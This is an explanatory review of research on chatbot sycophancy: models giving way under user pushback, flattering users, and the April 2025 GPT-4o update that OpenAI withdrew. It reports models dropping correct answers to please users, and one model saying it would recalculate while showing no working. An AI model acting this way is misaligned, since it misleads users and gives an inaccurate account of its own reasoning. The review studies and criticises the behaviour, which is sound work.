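Kim and colleagues also varied whether Theta's responses included links to sources. Among wrong answers without an explanation, adding links lowered agreement from 78% to 68%. It raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73%, so people judged both kinds of answer more accurately. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Giving users a way to check a chatbot's claims may do little for those who already find its answer convincing.

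All of these contradictions occurred within a single reply. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people worked on questions with the real ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and some saw it change its answer between replies when they asked again or challenged it. The researchers had suggested challenges such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". One participant, who remarked that ChatGPT didn't answer simple questions consistently, said "I don't trust it as much" and gave a different answer from the chatbot's.

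Another participant asked whether Tesla had launched its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant kept questioning it for three more rounds, checked the facts one at a time and reached the right answer. So a reversal can make people more careful as well as less trusting. Participants also said that seeing ChatGPT change its answer made them less confident in their own final answers, and that seeing it repeat an answer made them more confident. The study was too small to show how common these reactions are, and the researchers did not compare people who saw a reversal with people who didn't.

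This gives chatbots that hold their position a possibly undeserved advantage. Repeating an answer reassures people whether or not it is right, and a chatbot that is consistently wrong never changes its answer in a way that would alert them to the error.

### Assistants that gave way, and the missing test

Reversals also happened by accident in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, who had instructed the assistants to defend an assigned answer. The assistants gave up that answer in 4% of conversations, almost always when it was false. They gave up a false answer in 11% of conversations with someone who disagreed with it, and in 2.6% of those with someone who already agreed with it.

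Nearly half of the reversals came from one puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The starter reaches half of its tenth-day size on day nine. When the assistant had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of the conversations.

When the assistant disagreed with people and held its position, it persuaded 71% of them, but when it conceded, only 8% ended up with the answer it had first defended. The lower figure doesn't necessarily show a loss of trust, because the assistant was agreeing with the person by the end of such a conversation, so people who kept their own answer were also following its latest advice. Measuring the reversal's effect on trust would require looking at the next question, but concessions were most common in the fifth and last conversation (9% compared with 0.8% in the first), when no questions remained. The researchers don't report whether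 people who saw a concession trusted the assistant less afterwards.

None of these studies directly tests how a reversal after pushback affects trust. Carro's chatbot and the sycophantic one in the debugging experiment agreed from the start, and Theta gave only one reply to each question. Onlookers think better of a person who backs down on a question of fact after seeing good evidence, but it would be a guess to assume that users judge a chatbot the same way when it gives way to them.

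In a direct test, an assistant would answer a factual question and every user would raise the same objection. The assistant would then keep its answer, give way at once, or give way while citing new evidence, depending on the user's group. The researchers would also need to vary whether the first answer was right, because a user who later learned the truth might otherwise be reacting to the assistant's accuracy rather than to its yielding. They would have to measure how much users rely on the assistant when answering a later, unrelated question, because the user and the assistant no longer disagree about the first one once the assistant has given way.

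## How often chatbots give way, and how often they are right to

A user who applies Bayes' rule to a chatbot's reversal has to guess how often the chatbot gives way when she is right and how often it does so when she is wrong. Researchers can measure both rates by asking a model a question with a known answer, challenging its reply and recording whether the answer changes. Because the challenges are scripted and no users rate the model, the results can help show whether a reversal deserves cognitive trust, but not whether people actually trust the chatbot more or less after one.

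Sharma and colleagues introduced the test by asking five assistants questions on mathematics and general knowledge and answering each reply with their "Are you sure?" message. In one conversation, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but apologised and named India after the challenge. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes gave up right answers even after saying they were highly confident. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes another experiment from 2023, in which Laban and colleagues found that a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks.

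Those models are long out of date. A single rate of changed answers also doesn't show how many of the changes were improvements, which is what a user most needs to know.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user then challenges every answer. If it abandons 20% of its right answers and corrects 70% of its wrong ones (these figures are invented), it loses 16 right answers and gains 14. Fewer than half of its 30 reversals are corrections, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

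This model is three and a half times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, which sounds discerning. But it has four times as many right answers to lose. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, s the share of right answers it spoils and r the share of wrong answers it repairs, challenges improve its accuracy only when

(1 − a)r > as

Here is the same model, with the same 20% and 70%, on easier and harder sets of questions:

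| Right at first | Spoiled | Repaired | Right afterwards | Reversals that are corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 10 | 35 | 75 | 78% |
| 80 of 100 | 16 | 14 | 78 | 47% |
| 90 of 100 | 18 | 7 | 79 | 28% |

The more accurate a model becomes, the less its reversals are worth, unless it also becomes harder to talk out of a right answer.

Real users challenge only some answers. If a user who knows something about the subject objects to half of the 20 wrong answers and a tenth of the 80 right ones, the model corrects seven answers and changes one or two from right to wrong, so about four in five reversals are corrections. A reversal can therefore be good evidence that the new answer is right when the user knows something about the subject, but poor evidence when the user objects at random.

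SycEval, the test by Fanous and colleagues, reports changes from wrong to right answers separately from changes from right to wrong. As *FIGS* (2026) describes it, a challenger disputes models' answers to mathematical and medical questions at four levels of force, from plain contradiction to an invented citation. According to *PARROT* (2025), the models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right.

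That result is less reassuring than it looks. In the version of the test used in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the challenger offers the true answer if the model was wrong and a plausible wrong answer if it was right, with made-up support in both cases. A model that copied whatever it heard would therefore correct every mistake and spoil every right answer. Even the corrections aren't warranted revisions, since the support for them is fake.

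*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested how two small models responded to challenges such as simple expressions of doubt, claims of authority and emotional appeals. The models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, because a model that drops a wrong answer can still switch to another wrong one.

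Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested pressure from a group instead of a user. They showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers, who gave no proper reasons. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimous support for the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. The questions that a model gets wrong are probably harder, which may explain some of the difference. The averages also cover very different models. Qwen2.5-7B went along with the group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B rarely moved in either direction.

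### Rechecking and giving in

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including several released in 2026. They compared each challenge with a control in which they asked for the answer again without challenging it. The control matters because models' answers vary partly at random. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to about a quarter of its answers without being challenged, and a test without the control would have counted those changes as yielding.

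Each arithmetic problem had two possible answers, so a challenge implied the other answer equally clearly whether the model was right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The gap was 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently and 65 when the user expressed mild doubt. The model did this by redoing the calculation. In the control, 15% of its replies showed new working, compared with 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges, and about nine in ten of those reworked replies ended on the right answer.

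Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points, when the user confidently stated the opposite answer. It showed no calculation for most of its reversals. In one conversation, it said it would recalculate, showed no working and then gave a new, wrong value.

Comparing these two models only by how often they yielded would miss that one was checking its answer and the other was mostly giving in. For a user, a reversal that comes with new working is much better evidence than an apology, at least on problems the model can work through. But a detailed calculation can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's first answer with a full calculation containing a planted error, Sonnet corrected the error in only 57% and 38% of replies under two of the challenges.

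The wording of the challenge affects which models look most sycophantic. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points more than the control, and mild doubt moved it by 5. Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points for the opposing opinion and 22 for mild doubt. Across the models, the ranking for stated opinions was unrelated to the ranking for expressions of doubt.

### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

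Users complain that chatbots stick to their mistakes, and also that they give way at the first objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both tendencies in the same models. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy rate, had agreed, disagreed or given an answer they did not reveal. In half the conditions, they also hid Gemma's first answer from it.

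Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it could not. Seeing the first answer raised its confidence by about 21 points, although that answer was not new evidence. When the first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while its response to agreement was almost correct.

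For example, suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 56%

so it should keep its answer. If it overreacted by 2.6 times, its confidence would fall to about 27% and it would switch.

In an ordinary conversation, the model can see what it said before. Under those conditions, Gemma still gave disagreement twice the weight it should have, but its attachment to its first answer more than made up for this, leaving its final confidence about 9 points too high on average. The two errors nearly cancelled by chance. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same attachment. The criticism in these experiments came from another model whose accuracy was known, whereas most users don't tell a chatbot how often they are right.

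### Measuring revision without an answer key

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that works even when nobody knows the right answer. It compares the belief a model states after receiving some evidence with the belief Bayes' rule would give, using the model's own estimates. The test measures coherence, so a model can pass with beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

Say a model puts the chance that some action is morally acceptable at 40%. It also estimates that a certain further fact would hold 60% of the time if the action were acceptable and 30% of the time if it were not. On learning the fact, it should move to

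(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

If it moves to 65% instead, it has updated too much. Atwell and colleagues then ask the question again and add that the user believes the action is acceptable. Someone's opinion may be a little evidence, so they also run a version in which a named stranger holds the same belief. If the chatbot moves further for the user than for the stranger, they count the difference as sycophancy.

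All the models tested moved further for the user than for a stranger. In GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra movement was slight, equivalent on average to moving a belief from 50% to 52%. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, it was equivalent to moving from 50% to 76%. For GPT-4o mini, a stranger's opinion had a much larger effect than attributing the opinion to the user added, so most of its movement did not depend on whose opinion it was.

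Sycophancy brought models that had updated too little closer to the figure given by Bayes' rule, which the researchers regard as being right for the wrong reason. They also found that sycophancy increased the error of models that had updated too much, but this is nearly true by definition, because a belief that is already too high gets worse if it rises again. BASIL states the user's view as part of the question, so it measures how much an opinion shifts a model's belief, not whether the model takes back an answer the user has already read.

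### What would justify a change of opinion

On a question of opinion, a chatbot is right to change its answer only if it has a reason that it did not take into account the first time. If the woman who objects to driverless cars adds that her street has no pavement and that children walk in the road, the chatbot has grounds to change its view about her street, but not about driverless cars in general. If she says she would accept a higher total risk to avoid being hurt by a machine, it could also reasonably give her different advice while repeating the same facts about crashes. Her dislike of the cars alone is no reason to drop those facts.

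One way to check whether a chatbot is following the speaker is to see if it moves towards a woman who says the cars are dangerous, and just as far towards a neighbour who says they are safe. Naveed and Fain applied a similar check when they looked for models that told both sides of the same quarrel that they were not at fault.

By this standard, many changes of opinion are unjustified. Huang and Zhang gave models 240 short moral stories and challenged their answers without offering arguments. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 of its first answers, then called it wrong after a user disagreed fairly confidently. Models moved far more, by roughly 40 points, on stories where their first answers had been split, though Claude Opus 5 did not move at all. The larger shift is partly sensible, since an undecided judge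 should be easier to sway, but a bare opinion can hardly justify a change of that size.

Models also seem worse at telling good influence from bad on moral questions than on factual ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models with nudges towards better or worse answers. On factual questions, the models followed helpful nudges more often than harmful ones, and more capable models were more selective. On moral questions, they followed both at almost the same rate, regardless of capability. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models changed their answers more readily on moral disputes and professional law than on mathematics when challenged with a plausible argument for a wrong answer. However, it used an exam's answer key to decide which answers were wrong, and such a key is less reliable for moral disputes than for mathematics.

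### Long conversations and stored profiles

A chatbot can also move towards a user's position without pushback, because of what it has learned about them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking. The models answered with no background, with a student's conversation history, or with a short profile of the student drawn from that history.

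The first column of figures shows how often each model failed to suggest any fault. The others show the change in percentage points.

| Model | No background | With conversation history | With stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

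Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* presents this as an effect of long conversations, but the study compared answers with and without background and did not track changes from one message to the next. For three of the models, unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student also increased agreement, by 5 to 15 points, so some of the effect may come from the length of the text rather than from information about the user. The stored profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which could account for part of their larger effect.

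The researchers found clearer signs that the model moved towards users' own views on politics. Students rated how closely its explanations of policy matched their opinions. Giving the model the conversation history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model had guessed the student's politics accurately.

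Users can't easily allow for this kind of drift, because they never see the answer a stranger would get. The study followed students for only two weeks, so it can't show what happens over years, and the newest of the five models didn't change, unlike the others. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested models under pressure over several turns and also found that larger models did better, with up to 81% less sycophancy than smaller ones from the same family.

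### When a model refuses good corrections

A chatbot that rarely gives way to users may be ignoring other sources too. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user and how often they adopted one from a source that seemed trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. On half of the questions, the model had been wrong and the suggested answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the trustworthy source 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 followed the user only 21% of the time, but it followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, so its apparent lack of sycophancy was largely a resistance to new information of any kind.

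Instructions not to be sycophantic had a similar drawback. They mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less willing to accept answers from trustworthy sources. This reduction was closely correlated with the reduction in sycophancy toward the user (0.87 for the four frontier models).

Evidence on training comes from smaller models. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to keep right answers when a user pushed back without evidence. They then tested whether the models would still correct wrong answers after reading a relevant reference note. On a set of fact-checking questions, the trained Llama 3.1 8B was 33 points less likely to abandon a right answer than before training, but also about 50 points less likely to accept a good correction.

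The damage was common but not universal. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training cut the model's yielding by 42 points and made it slightly better at using evidence. Training on both skills together helped, but the skills still did not both improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

Even before training, the models corrected fewer of their mistakes when evidence came from the user than when it came from an unattributed note. Llama 3.1 corrected 61% of its mistakes when given a reference note, but 54% when the user presented the same text as their own view. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 54% and 40%. A user who finds a good source may therefore do better to paste it in than to paraphrase it as an opinion.

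*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found the same trade-off in six methods for making models resist group pressure. Each method that made models firmer also made them less open to correction. Models did better when they could check an answer themselves, as Sonnet 4.6 did by redoing its calculations.

Atwell and colleagues tried rewarding coherent updating instead of firmness. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most Bayesian answers, which reduced its errors and almost removed the user's special influence. That influence had been equivalent to moving a belief from 50% to 76%, and after training it was equivalent to moving one from 50% to 53%. But a stranger's opinion, which had hardly affected the model before, now had an influence equivalent to moving a belief from 50% to 66%.

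## Evidence from products in use, surveys and developers' rules

Scripted challenges show how often a model changes its position, but not how users react. Developers can observe those reactions in their own products but publish little about them. One exception is what OpenAI published about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, an update it withdrew within days because the model had become too agreeable.

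### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

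The update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People can give a thumbs-up as soon as they have read a reply, long before they learn whether the advice was good. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

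Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

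The company's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and *SpecEval* (2025) cites the episode as an example of the gap between such rules and a model's behaviour. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* collects reactions from outside the company, including one from Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all.

Short-term approval was a poor guide to how the public would receive the model. One possible reason is that a single agreeable reply can be pleasant, while the habit becomes obvious only after many. Another is that people posted screenshots of the model's replies, and onlookers tend to be more suspicious of flattery than the person receiving it. Or the people who complained may have been a minority, in which case the trial could have measured the average user's opinion correctly. OpenAI published no figures for the trial or the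 complaints, so we can't tell which explanation matters most.

OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it", which is plausible, but it reported no measure of trust and published no evidence that the update had lowered cognitive or affective trust. The backlash suggests that some people lost confidence in the model, though others may only have found it annoying.

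The episode is even weaker evidence about how users react when a chatbot changes its position to match theirs. The update made the model both more complimentary and more agreeable, and OpenAI didn't report how often the model dropped a position it had already stated. In *AI Sycophancy*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, LaMontagne recalls that the model would find a way to approve of a risky business idea. In that example the model agrees from the start, and a user who disliked the response might have been reacting to the praise, the bad advice or both.

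### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users protested again when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, OpenAI says GPT-5 gave over two-thirds fewer sycophantic replies than earlier versions.

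The August protests are weak evidence that people missed the sycophancy that had drawn complaints in April. The model the protesters wanted back was not the April update, which had lasted only a few days. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in much more than how readily it agreed, and many people disliked its cooler tone. The protesters were self-selected, and may have had little in common with the people who complained in April.

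Many of the protesters described the change as losing a companion. Sun and Wang counted a sense of personal loss as a sign of affective trust, and by that measure the protesters had a lot of it. Their protests are much weaker evidence about cognitive trust, because someone can miss a chatbot's company without believing everything it told them.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o also does not show that it deserved their trust. Tom's Hardware cites *Wall Street Journal* reports linking long exchanges with the model to seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. The reports do not establish that the model caused any of these, but at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI followed.

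### What people say they want

People tend to ask for the truth when they have not just been flattered or contradicted. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had taken part in the existing PRISM survey. Participants were asked to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe in two to five sentences what it should and shouldn't do. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, while most other values came up in fewer than a quarter.

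The answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it. The participants were also English-speaking online workers. Classifying their answers took some judgement, and when a second person independently classified a tenth of them, the two classifiers agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

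People who wanted a chatbot to be truthful might disagree about whether it should keep its position, because they meant different things by "truthful". Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Suppose a user disputes what a chatbot has said about the safety of driverless cars. Someone who wants sources might accept a change of position if the chatbot cited a good source. Someone who wants expert opinion would expect the chatbot to stay with what most experts think, which someone who wants unpopular views could see as bias.

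Many people also distinguished between what the chatbot should do by default and what it should do if asked. A chatbot can respect that distinction by giving both sides of an argument unless the user requests only one. The distinction would be much harder to learn from ratings that only record which of two answers somebody preferred.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports that the more than 1,000 people it surveyed around the world largely agreed with its rules for how its models should behave, and that it changed some of the rules where they disagreed. Like the PRISM answers, this is evidence about what people approve of in principle.

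#### Why ratings after use look different

Naveed and Fain contrast the PRISM findings with their own experiment, in which people trusted the ordinary model more than the chatbot that put accuracy first. The two studies had different participants, but there are also reasons why the same person might give both answers.

People who want the truth usually think they already have it, at least on subjects they care about, so they see a chatbot that agrees with them as truthful. Similarly, participants in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues thought the chatbot instructed to take their side was unbiased. Someone who sincerely wants a truthful chatbot could therefore trust a sycophantic one more.

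Another limitation of surveys is that participants can ask for truthfulness without having to choose between an accurate answer and feeling respected. Naveed and Fain's accurate chatbot fell furthest behind on making people feel respected. A more informative survey would ask people whether they want a chatbot to keep telling them they are wrong after they have objected twice.

Direct survey questions about trust can be just as hard to interpret. LaMontagne cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 74% of senior executives had more confidence in AI's advice than in advice from family and friends. By contrast, participants in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues still preferred to ask people they knew. The executives may have been thinking of business decisions, in which their relatives are not experts, and the figure doesn't show whether they would stay as confident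 in an AI that changed its answer to suit them.

#### How users test a chatbot

People who use chatbots every day disagree about how sycophantic the chatbots are. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* (to "glaze" is to flatter) describes a split among Reddit users. Some think ChatGPT flatters people much less than it used to, some find it as bad as ever, and others suspect the flattery has only become harder to spot.

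The journalist who wrote the article ran five small tests to find out. In one, the journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it only partly agreed. In a new conversation, the journalist claimed that social media had made people lonelier and less connected, and ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes", with some qualifications.

This is a simple form of the check described earlier for questions of opinion, and it works without knowing the right answer. But one pair of replies can't show much. Models' answers vary at random, and the evidence might favour one of the two claims, in which case a truthful chatbot should agree with it more. The test would have been stronger if the journalist had also asked the question several times without giving an opinion.

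In another test, the journalist claimed that AI-generated writing is usually easy to identify, first saying they knew little about AI and then saying they had been a technology journalist for 15 years. ChatGPT said the experience probably helped, but it still disputed the claim and suggested a blind test. That response seems about right, since expertise is some evidence that a person is correct. Both tests compared separate conversations, so neither showed whether ChatGPT would have changed an answer after the journalist objected to it.

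### Pushback in real conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured something closer to this in ordinary use. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another Claude model graded whether the replies were sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its positions when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

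| Conversations seeking personal guidance | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All topics | 9% |
| User did not push back | 9% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |

Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back, occurring in 18% of those conversations. One person, for example, asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth after the person objected. The 18% doesn't measure how often Claude yielded, because the grader could also have marked a conversation as sycophantic for excessive praise, and should not have counted warranted revisions.

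The figures also don't prove that pushback caused the difference. People may be more likely to object in emotional conversations, or when they have told only their side of a story, and either could make a chatbot more sycophantic even without the pushback. Longer conversations would also give Claude more chances to be sycophantic and users more chances to object.

Anthropic suggests that frequent pushback helps to explain why Claude did badly on relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. But if pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by nine percentage points on every topic, six points more pushback would raise it by only

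0.06 × 9 ≈ 0.5 points

Conversations about relationships differ from the overall average by 16 points. Pushback could explain much of that gap only if it affected Claude far more strongly in those conversations than in others. A more likely cause seems to be the one-sided accounts people give of their partners and friends, which Anthropic also mentions.

Anthropic used these findings to train its next models. It wrote artificial conversations in which people criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as though the earlier replies were their own. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about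 half as often as Opus 4.6.

Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute this improvement to the new training data, because much else had changed between the two models. It chose this method of testing because Claude tries to remain consistent within a conversation, which makes it harder for Claude to stop agreeing once it has started. Consistency can therefore prolong sycophancy. For example, a chatbot that has endorsed a user's unfair view of a partner would have to reverse its position to be honest.

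None of this measures trust, because Anthropic had only the text of the conversations and could not find out whether people believed Claude or followed its advice.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI announced a major revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic published its current document, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as placing more emphasis on character.

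OpenAI and Anthropic both want a model to change its position only when it has good reason to. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructed the model not to change its stance solely to agree with the user, which leaves it free to do so for a better reason. In a passage of the revised version that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need it. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be as confident as the evidence and reasoning justify, even if this means disagreeing with experts. The model must still judge how good a user's argument is, and models often did this badly in the tests on warranted revision.

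#### Insistence

Under the revised Spec, what a user can achieve by insisting depends on whether they are making a request or a factual claim. Mowshowitz describes a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check first, but it should place the order if the user confirms that they want an exception. A repeated request is a good reason to comply because the decision belongs to the user, whereas repeating a claim about crash statistics doesn't make it more likely to be true.

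Anthropic grades Claude more favourably when it keeps its position under challenge and speaks frankly, whatever the person wants to hear. The company also emphasises that good guidance should preserve the user's autonomy. A user who has heard Claude's objections to leaving a job without a plan can still decide to leave, and Claude can help them do it without pretending to have changed its mind.

#### Political questions

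The revised Spec gives the example of a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what both supporters and critics say. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* explains that the model should give a partisan account only if the user explicitly asks for one. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model must not assume the user wants one because of what it thinks they would like to hear.

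In its constitution, Anthropic likewise asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinions on them. Both companies therefore want their models to behave much like the consistent chatbot in Sun and Wang's experiment, which people found more irritating than the adaptive one.

A one-sided answer threatens calibrated trust less when the user requested it than when the model slants it without being asked, because the user knows it is one-sided. OpenAI applies the same idea to personal advice. In an example described by Infobae, a model helping someone compare job offers may take into account that they once said they wanted predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets them correct it. The recommendation can then differ from person to person while the facts about the jobs stay the same.

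Under OpenAI's rules, a model may adapt its tone to the user but should not adapt its stance. OpenAI removed most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style, reasoning that the form of a reply should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, but it still expects the model to approach questions objectively. Separating tone from stance makes sense in principle, but a warm tone could still make a balanced answer sound like agreement, as it may have done for some of Sun and Wang's participants.

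#### Whether following the rules affects trust

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, as the GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. The Supreme Court question is one of the easier ones. Deciding how far a model should change its position after a user has made three objections, one of them good, would be harder.

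*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Anthropic grades Claude for a similar purpose. Such tests can show whether a model follows the rules, but not whether users trust it more or less as a result.

No published result connects the companies' rules to users' trust. Naveed and Fain's experiment comes closest, because the accurate chatbot that lost trust had a similar rule about pushback. But its other instructions, on correction and praise, also made it blunter. A chatbot that followed either company's rules in a warmer tone might have been trusted more.

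LaMontagne reports that Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running an experiment at MIT that independently varies how people interact with a model and how the model answers. They adjust how far its answer shifts from the facts towards the user's belief and how much it flatters and reassures the user. They plan to test reliance by measuring how much weight people give the answer in their final judgement. Raux says that developers reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy in their models or whether the adjustments help or hurt.
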